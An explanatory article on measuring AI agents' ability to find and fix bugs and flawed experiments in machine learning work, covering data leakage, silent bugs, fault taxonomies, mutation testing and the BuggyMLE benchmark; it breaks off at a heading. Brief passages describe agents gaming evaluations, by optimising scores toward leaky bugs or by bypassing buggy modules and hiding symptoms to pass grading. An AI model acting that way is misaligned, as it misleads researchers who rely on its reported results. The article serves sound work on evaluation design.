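# Measuring AI ability to diagnose bugs and flawed experiments in machine learning work

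## What is being measured, and why does it matter for automated research?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Research in the field is mostly experimental: someone has an idea for a better method, writes code to try it, trains a model, compares scores and publishes a claim. AI agents, which are language models that call software tools in a loop, now do a good part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That ratio measures how much work people hand over, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, and an agent-workday does not replace a researcher's day.

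A flawed machine learning experiment can look sound. Code with a mistake often runs to the end and prints a plausible number, which then goes into a paper. Detecting these flaws is a separate skill from producing the experiment, and researchers test it by giving a model work with a known flaw and counting what it finds. They need to take some care in deciding what qualifies as finding a flaw and how to count the findings.

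### One experiment, from data to claim

Suppose a team has 10,000 chest X-rays from 4,000 patients, with each X-ray labeled by a radiologist as pneumonia or healthy. The team has invented a neural network layer and a way of cropping the images, and wants to know whether the layer makes the network more accurate.

The team first splits the data into three sets. The network learns from the training set of about 8,000 images, and the team uses a validation set of 1,000 to choose between versions of the network. The last 1,000 images, the test set, are not used until the end, when they provide the score for publication. That score estimates how the network would do on new patients, but only if no information about the test images has influenced the training or the team's choices. Such influence is called data leakage. The easiest way to cause it here is to split the data at random by image. Many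 patients have several X-rays, so the same person ends up in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well by matching a familiar ribcage or pacemaker to a label from training. The test score is then too high, even though the code runs without crashing.

The team then trains the network, which has millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program feeds the network a batch of images, computes the loss (a number for how far the predictions are from the labels), and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times, and the plot of the loss over the run is called the loss curve. A bug, or fault, is a mistake in code, data handling or configuration that makes the program do something other than intended. If a bug shuffles the images but leaves the labels in their old order, the curve barely falls and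 anyone who looks at it will worry. But if a bug leaves the new layer off the list of parameters to update, the layer keeps its random starting values while the rest of the network adapts to it, and the curve looks fine. This is a silent bug, one that raises no error, and the team will publish a claim about a layer that was never trained.

The team trains versions with different settings, such as the size of the nudges, and keeps the one with the best validation score. If someone looks at test scores while choosing, the test set has leaked again, but this leak leaves no trace in the code.

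Each run also depends on random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and changing it might move the accuracy by half a point. The team compares its method with a baseline, here the same network without the new layer or the new cropping. If it reports the best of five seeds for its own method and a single seed for the baseline, it can show a gain even when the new method is no better. If the team tried forty settings for its own network and left the baseline on defaults, the comparison is confounded because the two networks differ in tuning as well as in design. Since the team changed two things at once, it also needs an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. Without a run that keeps the cropping and drops the layer, the team can't rule out that the cropping accounts for the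 whole improvement.

Finally, the team concludes that the new layer improves pneumonia detection because accuracy is 91.0% with it and 90.2% without it, a difference of eight images in a test set of 1,000. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 60 of the images, the new one is right on 34 of those and the old one on 26. Sixty fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. So the result would not support the claim even if all the code were correct.

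Who can detect an error depends on where it occurs. The frozen layer is almost impossible to notice from the finished paper, and the code doesn't show how many seeds the team discarded.

### Detection, localization, diagnosis and repair

In the example where patients appear on both sides of the split, a reviewer who remarks that the accuracy looks too good for this kind of data has *detected* a problem. *Localization* means pointing to the line that shuffles images before splitting them. *Diagnosis* means explaining that the code splits by image when it should split by patient, so the network can exploit patient identity. *Repair* means splitting by patient and rerunning everything, because every later number came from the contaminated split.

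In practice, detecting a bug, finding its cause and repairing it are separate tasks. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises a field report by OpenAI and academic partners in which agents rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, in a faster programming language. Two of the more advanced methods at first had mistakes that were not easy to see in the results. In one of them, the agent had inverted a control parameter, so the program used the reciprocal of the intended value. The researchers found a second bug, in the calculation itself, only when they ran a calibration test on thousands of synthetic datasets with known answers. The test draws a true value at random, generates data from it, runs the program on the data, and records where the true value ranks among the program's estimates. The ranks spread evenly if the program is correct, but the faulty program's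 histogram of ranks sloped, although earlier tests of agreement had found nothing. The slope showed that there was a bug but not which line to change. The inverted parameter, by contrast, is trivial to repair once somebody has understood it.

Repair can also happen without diagnosis. An engineer whose training run keeps diverging may shrink the weight updates until it stabilizes, without removing the corrupt images that caused the problem. A test that scores only whether the run recovers would give full marks for that, just as a test that scores only detection would reward a reviewer who writes "possible data leakage" on everything. A 60% score for detection therefore measures a very different ability from a 60% score for repair. It also matters whether the checker used static review (reading alone) or investigative debugging (running the code, adding measurements and testing guesses about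 the cause).

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three numbers describe how well a person or program checks for errors. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags.

Suppose agents have produced 1,000 results, of which 200 are flawed, and a checker has 70% recall and a 20% false positive rate. The checker catches 140 of the flawed results but also flags 160 of the 800 sound ones.

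| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Sound | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

More than half of the 300 flags are false alarms, so precision is 47% (140/300). Of the 700 results that pass, 60 are wrong. The checker therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 8.6%, which is worth having, but it also holds back a fifth of the correct results until someone rechecks them.

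Precision depends on how common flaws are, as well as on the checker. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of flawed items,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

If half of the results were flawed, the same checker would have a precision of 78%. If only one in twenty were flawed, precision would drop to 16%, and someone would have to investigate about five false alarms for every six flags. Test designers choose how many items contain planted errors, which are put in on purpose so that the right answer is known. Precision measured on a test that is half flawed is therefore a poor guide to precision in a laboratory where most work is sound. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided the planted errors resemble natural ones.

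Recall by itself is close to meaningless, because a checker that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Adding a second checker catches more flawed results but also flags more sound ones. If the second checker has the same rates, errs independently of the first, and a result must pass both, the number of flawed results that survive falls from 60 to 18, but the number of sound results under suspicion rises from 160 to 288. If both checkers are copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the number of flawed results that survive will be closer to 60.

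### Does checking limit automation?

The ability to diagnose bugs and flawed experiments may matter for automated research because the time spent checking work limits how much agents can speed it up. Imagine a project that takes 80 hours to produce and 20 hours to check. If agents make production ten times faster and checking time stays the same, the project takes 28 hours, more than two thirds of it checking. Even if production took no time, the 20 hours of checking would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed a factor of five. OpenAI says that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It lists catching bugs during training among the steps that must all go right.

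If teams skip the checking, errors stay in and later work builds on them. Suppose a new result rests on ten earlier ones, all of which passed the checker in the example. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is $0.914^{10}$, about 41%. With no checker it is $0.8^{10}$, about 11%. These figures are too low as forecasts, since many flaws do not matter to later work, but they show how an error rate that is tolerable in single results can become intolerable when results build on each other.

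In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, then withdrew three within a day (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

There is decent evidence that AI agents have begun to produce research faster than people can review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a scope, the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error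 in the part they had checked, but the error rate in the rest is unknown. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among respondents who save time by using AI, 46% spend over a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The agents worked mostly in theoretical fields, where a reader can follow an argument on paper, but checking an experimental claim in machine learning may require rerunning the experiment.

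OpenAI's September post gives one measure of how much human help agents still need on research tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a correction, a clarification or a change of plan, so this share isn't an error rate. It also covers only tasks that an automated classifier judged successful, and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes, which are presumably the hardest to check.

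OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), instead measures the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. OpenAI's estimate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October for four-to-eight-hour tasks, and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) noted. The share also varies widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. A monitoring task can succeed on a healthy run with nothing to catch, so the 79% does not measure recall, the share of actual problems that agents catch.

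Naam applies a stricter standard to the same company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimating the length of tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. The 20% failure rate happens to match the worked example above, though many failures are obvious and need no checker. The harmful failures are those that look like successes, and none of these company figures counts them separately.

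#### "Checking is easier than producing"

One reply is that checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it, as with a sudoku. Mathematics has gone furthest in making checking easier, with proof assistants such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step of an argument. When OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, the search took 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took 17 more, by Gusev and Bernal Neira's account. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim. The manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October came from a group that had no Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. This fits the reply well, since the errors turned up in work that lacked the computer check.

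*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate science, finds that checks are strongest at the coding and execution stages, where a program either runs or does not and its results can be scored on held-out data. At other stages, it concludes, agents can often produce research before the field has a reliable way to judge it. One project in the field report that The Decoder describes compared a rewritten genomics tool with the original on 10,000 short DNA reads, and for reads of the simpler type the two agreed in 99.815% of cases. This is a good check, but it requires a trustworthy original, which a new experiment does not have.

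In machine learning, the score on held-out test data is supposed to be an independent check, but it comes from the same code as everything else. In the X-ray experiment, the leak raises the score that should have exposed it. An agent that optimises the score will, if anything, tend towards bugs of this kind. Automated tests of ordinary software also accept many inadequate solutions. The Decoder cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

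AI reviewers might fill the gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents write papers on the research questions of two unpublished studies, and the studies' original authors rejected both papers. The agents' own final reviews broadly agreed with the human experts on many of the limitations. Kirgis and colleagues see in this a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that the models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, the case for AI reviewers is considerably stronger. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The false positive rate can't be measured without some good papers, so the result is weak evidence.

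The reply seems right when a check is mechanical and independent of what it checks. But nobody has such a check for a typical machine learning claim, which depends on a series of choices about data splits, seeds and baselines.

#### "Human research is full of errors too"

The other reply is that science has always carried on despite unreliable results. Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that tracks corrections to the scientific record, reported in July that its database held over 65,000 retractions, and those are only the failures that somebody caught. Many errors are also harmless. For example, the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to a prominent study of a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories, after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. Retraction Watch reports that, according to the researchers, the findings still hold after a reanalysis.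 On this view, agents might also be able to work with a literature as flawed as the one people have relied on.

This is a reasonable argument against demanding perfection. Human reviewers miss plenty of errors, and a fair test of an AI checker compares it with them. But tolerance for errors depends on how many there are and how quickly others build on them. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that a study published in May 2025, which claimed that ChatGPT improves students' learning, was cited hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it. Those citations accumulated at the pace of human research, whereas *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that run thousands of experiments in hours. At ten times the volume, the worked example would leave 600 undetected errors in circulation and 3,000 flags for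 the same few people to investigate.

Publishing also relies on authors checking their own work before reviewers do, as Gusev and Bernal Neira argue. Automation tends to remove that first check, because a researcher who produces more than they can read has skipped it. References give a rough idea of the result. An audit of biomedical papers found at least one invented reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and in one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026, Retraction Watch reports. The rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, though that does not prove they caused it. Authors and reviewers let more invented references through even though these are about the easiest errors to check for, and take far less work to find than a leaked test set.

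## Which bugs occur in machine learning code, and how are they planted in tests?

If the bugs planted in a test are unlike the mistakes programmers make, a high score is weak evidence that a checker would do well on real work. Test designers therefore need a record of the bugs that occur in practice and a way to put similar ones into working programs.

### The faults that developers report

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, catalogued faults in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. They started with public documents about programs built on TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, which are libraries for building neural networks. They took 477 discussions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They also took 271 problem reports and proposed changes, and 311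 recorded edits, from GitHub, where programmers store and revise shared code. At least two of them read each of the 1,059 documents and labelled the cause of the problem. Only 149 described an identifiable fault specific to deep learning.

They then interviewed 20 developers, half of them researchers and half practitioners, opening with a general question about the bugs they had met. This added 226 instances, for a total of 375 instances of 92 types of fault, in five top-level categories:

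- Training is the largest category. It covers the data, its preparation, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update. One interviewee found that changing the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 could move accuracy by 10 to 15%.
- Model covers the structure of the network. One team assumed it needed at least four layers in each half of its network, and got better results with about half as many.
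- Tensors and inputs covers arrays of numbers (tensors) with the wrong shape, type or format. One interviewee's program loaded images with the colour channels first when they should have come last. It ran anyway, and the interviewee never understood how.
- GPU usage covers the processors that do the training. An example is a faulty transfer of data to the GPU.
- API covers calls to the framework that break its rules, such as a call that is missing or in the wrong place.

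The bugs found in the public documents differed from those raised in the interviews. Wrong tensor shapes were the most common bug in the documents, with 21 cases compared with 5 in the interviews. Interviewees more often mentioned missing preprocessing (22 mentions), a poorly chosen network structure (15) and too little training data (14), which never came up in the documents. A likely reason is that a shape mismatch usually stops the program with an error message that a developer can paste into a question, while having too little data produces no error message. A test built from public bug reports will therefore tend to have too many bugs that are easy to notice.

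Humbatova and colleagues checked the result with a survey of 21 other developers. For 13 of the 15 groups of faults in the questionnaire, at least half of the respondents had encountered that kind of fault. Problems with training data were the most common. 95% of respondents had encountered them, and 78% of those said they took a lot of effort to identify and fix. None of the respondents who had encountered wrong tensor shapes said that about them. The survey is small, and 13 of the 21 respondents were personal contacts of the researchers, but the difference in reported effort is large enough to take seriously.

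The taxonomy uses "fault" more broadly than most tests of bug-finding do. For example, it counts having too many layers in a network as a fault, even though the network does what its author intended and the author just made a poor choice. Faults like this are hard to plant as errors with a definite right answer, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about how many layers are too many.

### Silent bugs

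Silent bugs are probably the most worth planting, because people can notice a crash without a checker. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) looked for them in Keras and TensorFlow, where one mistake can affect every program built on top. Among 1,168 closed bug reports, it found 77 silent bugs that users had reproduced and developers had fixed. The largest group, about 30%, caused wrong calculations. Another 21% made the framework mishandle a setting, and 13% changed a model when someone saved and reloaded it. The rest displayed misleading messages, gave wrong shapes or structures, or wasted time and memory.

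One of the calculation bugs was an ordinary averaging mistake in Keras, which computed the loss for each batch and then took a plain average over the batches, although the last batch is often smaller. With a loss of 10 on a batch of two examples and 9 on a batch of one, it reported 9.5 instead of 9.67, the average over the three examples. This bug affected only the reported number, but others did more damage. In one report, a model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50% after its user saved and reloaded it. Tambon and colleagues rated 13 of the 23 calculation bugs at the top of their four-level severity scale, which means that the model's results changed completely.

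They also surveyed 103 TensorFlow users, 73% of whom considered silent bugs more of a problem than bugs that crash or hang. For each kind of silent bug, between 28% and 55% said that they had encountered it. It's hard to know what to make of those percentages, because people can't report a bug they never noticed. One respondent admitted that he or she might have missed a wrong setting if the model trained acceptably anyway. The 77 bugs have the same limitation, since somebody had to notice each of them first. (BuggyMLE, a test of AI agents that the next section covers, uses "silent" more narrowly, for bugs that leave the validation score intact and harm only the test predictions.)

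Silent bugs in users' own code can be just as small. This PyTorch program trains a network and then measures its accuracy on the test set:

```python
model.train()
for images, labels in train_loader:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(images), labels)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()

correct = 0
with torch.no_grad():          # model.eval() is missing
    for images, labels in test_loader:
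        predictions = model(images).argmax(dim=1)
        correct += (predictions == labels).sum().item()
print(correct / len(test_set))
```

Suppose the network uses dropout, which switches off a random share of its neurons at each training step so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. All the neurons should be on during testing. The first line puts the network in training mode and no later line takes it out, so dropout stays active while the program measures accuracy. The line with `no_grad` only stops PyTorch from preparing for parameter updates and does not turn dropout off.

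The program prints a plausible accuracy that is probably somewhat too low. If the baseline has no dropout, its score is unaffected, so the comparison is unfair to the new method. A reader can find the bug only by noticing that a line is missing. Someone who can run the code can check more easily by measuring the accuracy twice without retraining. The two numbers should be identical, but here they will usually differ.

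Training on many GPUs at once can introduce other bugs. In the most common arrangement, each GPU computes an update from its own share of the data, and the program averages the updates. If the code that divides up the data is missing, eight GPUs may all receive the same 32 images. The average of eight identical updates is the same as any one of them, so the loss still falls, but the run learns from 32 images per step instead of 256 and uses eight times the compute it needs. The averaging mistake from Keras can also occur here. If one GPU holds 900 words of text and another holds 100, a plain average of their losses gives each word on the second GPU nine times the weight of each word on the first.

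Both bugs disappear when the program runs on a single GPU, a natural way to simplify it for debugging. Humbatova and colleagues found a few related faults, such as processes that share state incorrectly, but only one remark from their interviews fell under the GPU usage category of their taxonomy. The taxonomy is therefore a poor guide to how often distributed training goes wrong.

### Planting bugs by mutation

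Software engineers have planted bugs for decades to grade test suites, the automatic checks that come with a program. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests again. The changed program is a mutant, and the rule for making the change is an operator. If a test that used to pass now fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score. A test designer can also grade a human or AI reviewer by handing over the mutants and counting how many of the planted bugs the reviewer finds.

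Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted mutation testing to deep learning. Five of their operators damage the training data by duplicating, deleting, mislabeling or reordering examples, or by adding noise. Three others change the training program by removing a layer, adding a layer, or removing a layer's activation functions (the non-linear steps without which stacked layers are equivalent to a single layer). Each of these changes requires retraining the network, which is slow, so Ma and colleagues added eight operators that alter a trained network directly.

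The mutation operators were meant to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human mistakes. When Humbatova and colleagues compared the operators with their taxonomy of real faults, only 6 of the 92 types of fault had a match. No real fault corresponded to altering a network after training. Mutants made that way are also no use for testing a code reviewer, because their code contains no bug.

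In 2021, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella introduced DeepCrime, a tool that plants bugs using operators based on studies of real faults. They proposed 35 operators and implemented 24, according to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025). For example, operators can lower the learning rate, change the number of passes through the data, swap the loss function, or relabel some of the training examples. Many have an adjustable setting, such as the percentage of labels to falsify. DeepCrime searches for a setting at which the tests can detect the bug, but not trivially.

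### When have the tests caught a mutant?

An ordinary program gives the same output every time, so one failed test is enough to detect a planted bug. A neural network retrained with a different seed misclassifies somewhat different test images. Under the simplest rule, a test set kills a mutant (a version with a planted bug) if the original network classifies some image correctly and the mutant does not. This rule would usually also kill an unmodified copy of the program retrained with a new seed.

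Ma and colleagues noticed that a large test set kills mutants too easily under this rule. Their remedy was to count kills separately for each class of image:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{number of (mutant, class) pairs killed}}{\text{number of mutants} \times \text{number of classes}}.$$

With 20 mutants and ten classes, there are 200 mutant-class pairs, and a test set that kills 150 of them scores 0.75. Scoring by pairs makes a perfect score harder to reach, but it does not separate the effect of the mutation from the effect of the random seed.

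Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a better rule in 2020, which DeepCrime builds on. They train the original and the mutant several times each, and count the mutant as killed only if the scores differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose someone trains each program ten times. The original averages 0.900 accuracy and the mutant 0.892, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs in both cases. The usual statistic for comparing two averages is

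$$t = \frac{0.900 - 0.892}{0.010\sqrt{2/10}} \approx 1.8.$$

With ten runs each, $t$ has to exceed about 2.1 to be significant at the conventional 5% level. If the two programs were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. The runs don't reliably distinguish the mutant from the original program, so it survives.

The mutation may still be harmful. If it lowers the score by 0.8 percentage points, an experiment with ten runs each of the original and the mutant would detect the loss only about 40% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 26 runs each. With one run each, the mutant would score higher more than a quarter of the time. This makes debugging by experiment difficult for an AI agent, which may find and fix the bug and then see the score fall.

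As a result, test designers who keep only the mutants that a statistical test can distinguish end up with bugs that do more damage than many natural ones. To keep the other mutants as well, they need some other reason to call the change a bug, such as a written specification that the code violates.

### Bugs written by language models

A language model can write bugs that no fixed operator covers. The designer gives it a working program and asks for a certain kind of mistake, such as one in the data handling, that doesn't stop the program from finishing. The model returns the edited program and a note on what it changed. A script then runs both versions, several times if training is random, and discards edits that crash or have no effect. A person should also read the remaining edits, because the note may be wrong and the model may have left a comment that gives away the bug.

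In the X-ray experiment from the previous section, healthy images might outnumber pneumonia images three to one. The program compensates by giving pneumonia more weight in the loss. A language model could plant a bug by rewriting the step that computes the weights so that it lists them from the most common class to the least common, while the loss function reads them in label order. If pneumonia has the first label, it gets the small weight intended for healthy images. The program still runs, but the network learns to miss pneumonia. A general-purpose operator would be unlikely to produce this bug, because the bug depends on which class each weight is for.

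The drawback of this flexibility is that the model's edit may contain a second mistake that the note leaves out, or may not be a mistake at all. The test could also be circular, because a language model presumably tends to write the kinds of bugs that were common in its training text, and these may be the ones it recognises most easily. If the same model, or a closely related one, then takes the test, its recall could be misleadingly high. Designers can check for this by having several models write bugs and comparing each model's recall on its own bugs with its recall on the others'.

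### How real are the real bugs?

The alternative is to collect real bugs. Morovati and colleagues did this in 2023 with Defects4ML, a set of 100 pairs of faulty and fixed programs from GitHub, Stack Overflow and earlier collections. Collecting real bugs is slow. Ahmed and colleagues report that Morovati's team could reproduce only about 3% of the deep learning faults they found on either site.

In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined all 490 bugs in Defects4ML and four other collections. They excluded 185 entries for reasons such as dead links, duplicates and questions that did not describe a bug. In seven Defects4ML entries, the "faulty" program was the same as the fixed one or differed only in variable names and print statements. The researchers then compared each of the remaining 305 bugs with the discussion or code change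 it came from, and applied four conditions.

| Condition | Bugs that meet it |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the source | 52.8% |
| The fix matches the source | 72.8% |
| The training data match the source | 71.8% |
| The training data are realistic | 42.6% |
| All four | 15.4% (47 bugs) |

Some rebuilt bugs differ greatly from the originals. One bug in the DeepLocalize collection comes from a Stack Overflow user whose network predicted zero whenever the right answer was negative. The user had loaded a file of chemical toxicity data and showed some of the target values in the post. Whoever rebuilt the bug did not have the file, so they arranged those target values in eight columns and used them as the whole dataset. The network in the collection therefore trains on data unrelated to the original task.

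Stack Overflow is the source of 84% of the 305 bugs, and its posts often leave out part of the code or the data. People who build a collection have to fill the gaps. Jahangirova and colleagues argue that the result is then not very different from planting bugs by hand, and I think that is the right way to read the 15.4%. *(A rebuilt bug can still be a perfectly good test item.)*

 It only loses its claim to show what developers get wrong.

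Jahangirova and colleagues also tried to reproduce the bugs. They waived the two conditions on data for bugs that concern only tensor shapes, which left 90 candidates, and ran the faulty and fixed versions of each 20 times. They reproduced 49 bugs. Of these, 29 came from a collection of shape errors, which are the least interesting for testing a checker because they crash the program. The other 20 came from the 46 candidates in the remaining collections. For nine of the Defects4ML bugs they failed to reproduce, the faulty and fixed versions did not differ significantly in performance, as in the example with ten runs.

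For a bug that lowers performance, their strict standard required the worst run of the fixed program to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one. A real bug that lowers the score by 0.8 points would almost never pass if runs vary by a full point. The low success rate is therefore partly a result of the standard, though missing software versions and fixes that made things worse also contributed.

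### Do mutants behave like real bugs?

The same study compared the 305 bugs with DeepCrime's operators. Even applying several operators in turn could fully recreate only 20% of the bugs. The figure rises to 43% without two collections that DeepCrime could not have recreated, one limited to shape errors and the other to programs that do not use Keras. The real bugs combined 1.8 faults on average, and one combined 13, whereas DeepCrime makes a single change per mutant.

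A mutant might still have the same effects as a real bug even if the two look different. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 86 reproducible bugs, leaving out those that crash. Starting from the fixed version of each program, they made mutants with DeepCrime and with DeepMutation++, a tool that alters a network after it has been trained. They prepared five trained copies of every version. For each test input, they computed a killing probability, the share of the five copies in which the fixed program was right and the altered program wrong.

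They then compared the killing probabilities of a mutant, $m(t)$, with those of the real bug, $b(t)$, over all test inputs $t$:

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m(t), b(t))}{\sum_t m(t)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m(t), b(t))}{\sum_t \max(m(t), b(t))}.$$

Coupling is high if the inputs that expose the mutant also expose the real bug. Overlap is high only if the reverse is also true. For example, if four test images expose the mutant with probabilities 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0, and the real bug with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.8, coupling is 1.4/1.6, or 0.88. Overlap is only 1.4/3.4, or 0.41, because the last two images often expose the real bug but never the mutant.

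DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 bugs and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in DeepCrime's favour. Both advantages were statistically significant. The resemblance was still modest, as most DeepCrime operators had a median coupling a little above 0.5 and a median overlap of about 0.15 to 0.25. Mutants resembled bugs in the training data less closely than they resembled bugs in the program. Low averages are expected because each real bug was compared with every mutant of its program, including unrelated ones. Some individual mutants reached a coupling near 1 with program bugs.

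Part of DeepCrime's advantage may come from retraining. Any retrained network will get some borderline images wrong that the original got right. The real bugs and the DeepCrime mutants both involve retraining, so they can share these errors for reasons unrelated to the bug. DeepMutation++, by contrast, leaves most of the network unchanged. Retraining the fixed program with new seeds and treating the resulting networks as mutants would show how much coupling comes from retraining alone.

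More importantly for tests of AI reviewers, Ahmed and colleagues measured which inputs fail, not what the code looks like. Their results help show whether a planted bug would produce realistic symptoms for an agent that runs experiments, but not whether it is as hard to spot by reading the code as a natural bug. A single odd setting in otherwise tidy code could well be easier to spot.

### Choosing a source of bugs

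| | Realism | Cost | Certainty of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written operators | Limited range, one change at a time | Cheap to write, but retraining can take days | High for the location, lower for the harm |
| Language models | Potentially broad, with a risk of favouring familiar mistakes | Cheap to generate, plus runs and human review | Depends on the review |
| Mined bugs | Highest if the code and data match the source | Months of searching and repair of old software | Good if the fix reproduces |

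Another disadvantage of using mined bugs to test language models is that the posts and fixes are public, so a model may have been trained on the answer. Planting a bug in a private or newly written program avoids this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer planted bugs even if they are somewhat less realistic.

With either kind of planting, the designer knows where the planted bug is but not whether the rest of the program is correct. If the original program had an undiscovered bug, a checker that correctly reports it will be marked as raising a false alarm. A careful designer has people review the apparent false alarms before computing precision, because a good checker may well find real bugs that are missing from the answer key.

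## How well do AI agents find and fix bugs in machine learning code?

The best agents can fix almost any single bug planted in a machine learning program, but they rarely fix all the bugs in a program that has ten. The main evidence comes from *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents planted bugs in working machine learning programs and other agents tried to remove them.

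Two tests from 2025 were steps towards this. DSDBench covers data science code, including programs with several bugs at once and "multi-hop" errors, where the mistake is on a different line from the one that fails. MLDebugging covers code that combines several libraries. Wu and colleagues point out that people wrote or checked every task in both tests by hand, which limits the number of tasks and makes it hard to vary their difficulty. In BuggyMLE, agents plant the bugs, so the number of bugs is adjustable. The agent under test gets a whole repository (all the files of a project) and a command line, and the grader retrains the model to score the repair.

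### How BuggyMLE plants bugs and grades repairs

The benchmark, BuggyMLEBench-Lite, contains 22 repositories. Each is a complete program for a past competition on Kaggle, a site that scores entrants' predictions on hidden test data. The tasks include finding cancer in tissue images, recognising whale calls and predicting taxi fares.

An agent called the injector explores the clean repository and edits it to introduce plausible mistakes, anywhere from data loading to the final output. It chooses the types of bug itself, within a budget for how many files, lines and separate blocks of code to change. A script then runs the edited program. The edits pass only if the program crashes, or if its score gets worse by more than three standard deviations of the clean program's variation between runs. If nobody has measured that variation, the score must get worse by at least 10%. A program that finishes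 must also produce a valid score. If the edits fail, the injector gets feedback and tries again, up to five times.

This is a high threshold. In the previous section's example, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so a bug would have to lower accuracy by more than three points to meet it, and the mutation that reduced accuracy by 0.8 points would be excluded. The threshold also excludes mistakes that raise the score, as leaked test data can.

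Some of the injector's edits may be harmless, so another agent, the oracle, measures what each one does. It undoes edits, starting with those most likely to matter, until the clean score returns. Then it applies each edit alone to the clean program and checks whether the score gets worse. Edits that have no effect are decoys and don't need to be fixed. In the original pool, 97 of the 364 edits did not materially change the test score. Testing edits one at a time could still mislabel two that do harm only in combination.

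The solver is the agent under test. It receives the buggy repository, a description of the competition and the clean program's score, but not the clean code or any description of the bugs. It can run commands, edit any file and retrain the model, within a limit of 40 to 80 turns.

The expected score is a strong hint, because an agent can use it to estimate roughly how much damage the remaining bugs are causing. In one repository, for identifying who wrote a passage of text, an agent fixed seven of ten bugs in a single turn. It then saw that its loss was 0.429 when it should have been 0.416, and kept searching until it had found the other three. A researcher running a new experiment has no expected score to compare against. Also, because every repository contains at least one bug, BuggyMLE doesn't measure whether agents can detect that code has a bug or how often they raise false alarms.

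Finally, the evaluator runs the repaired program in a fresh environment. A full repair has to meet three conditions:

- The score is at least 99% as good as the clean program's.
- The program still runs the modules that the injector changed, so the solver can't pass by writing a new script that avoids them.
- A language model compares the code at each verified bug with the original and finds a genuine fix, not a workaround that hides the symptom. One missed bug fails the whole repository.

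The judge for the last condition is Claude Haiku 5.5, which is also one of the contestants.

### Results from one bug to fifty

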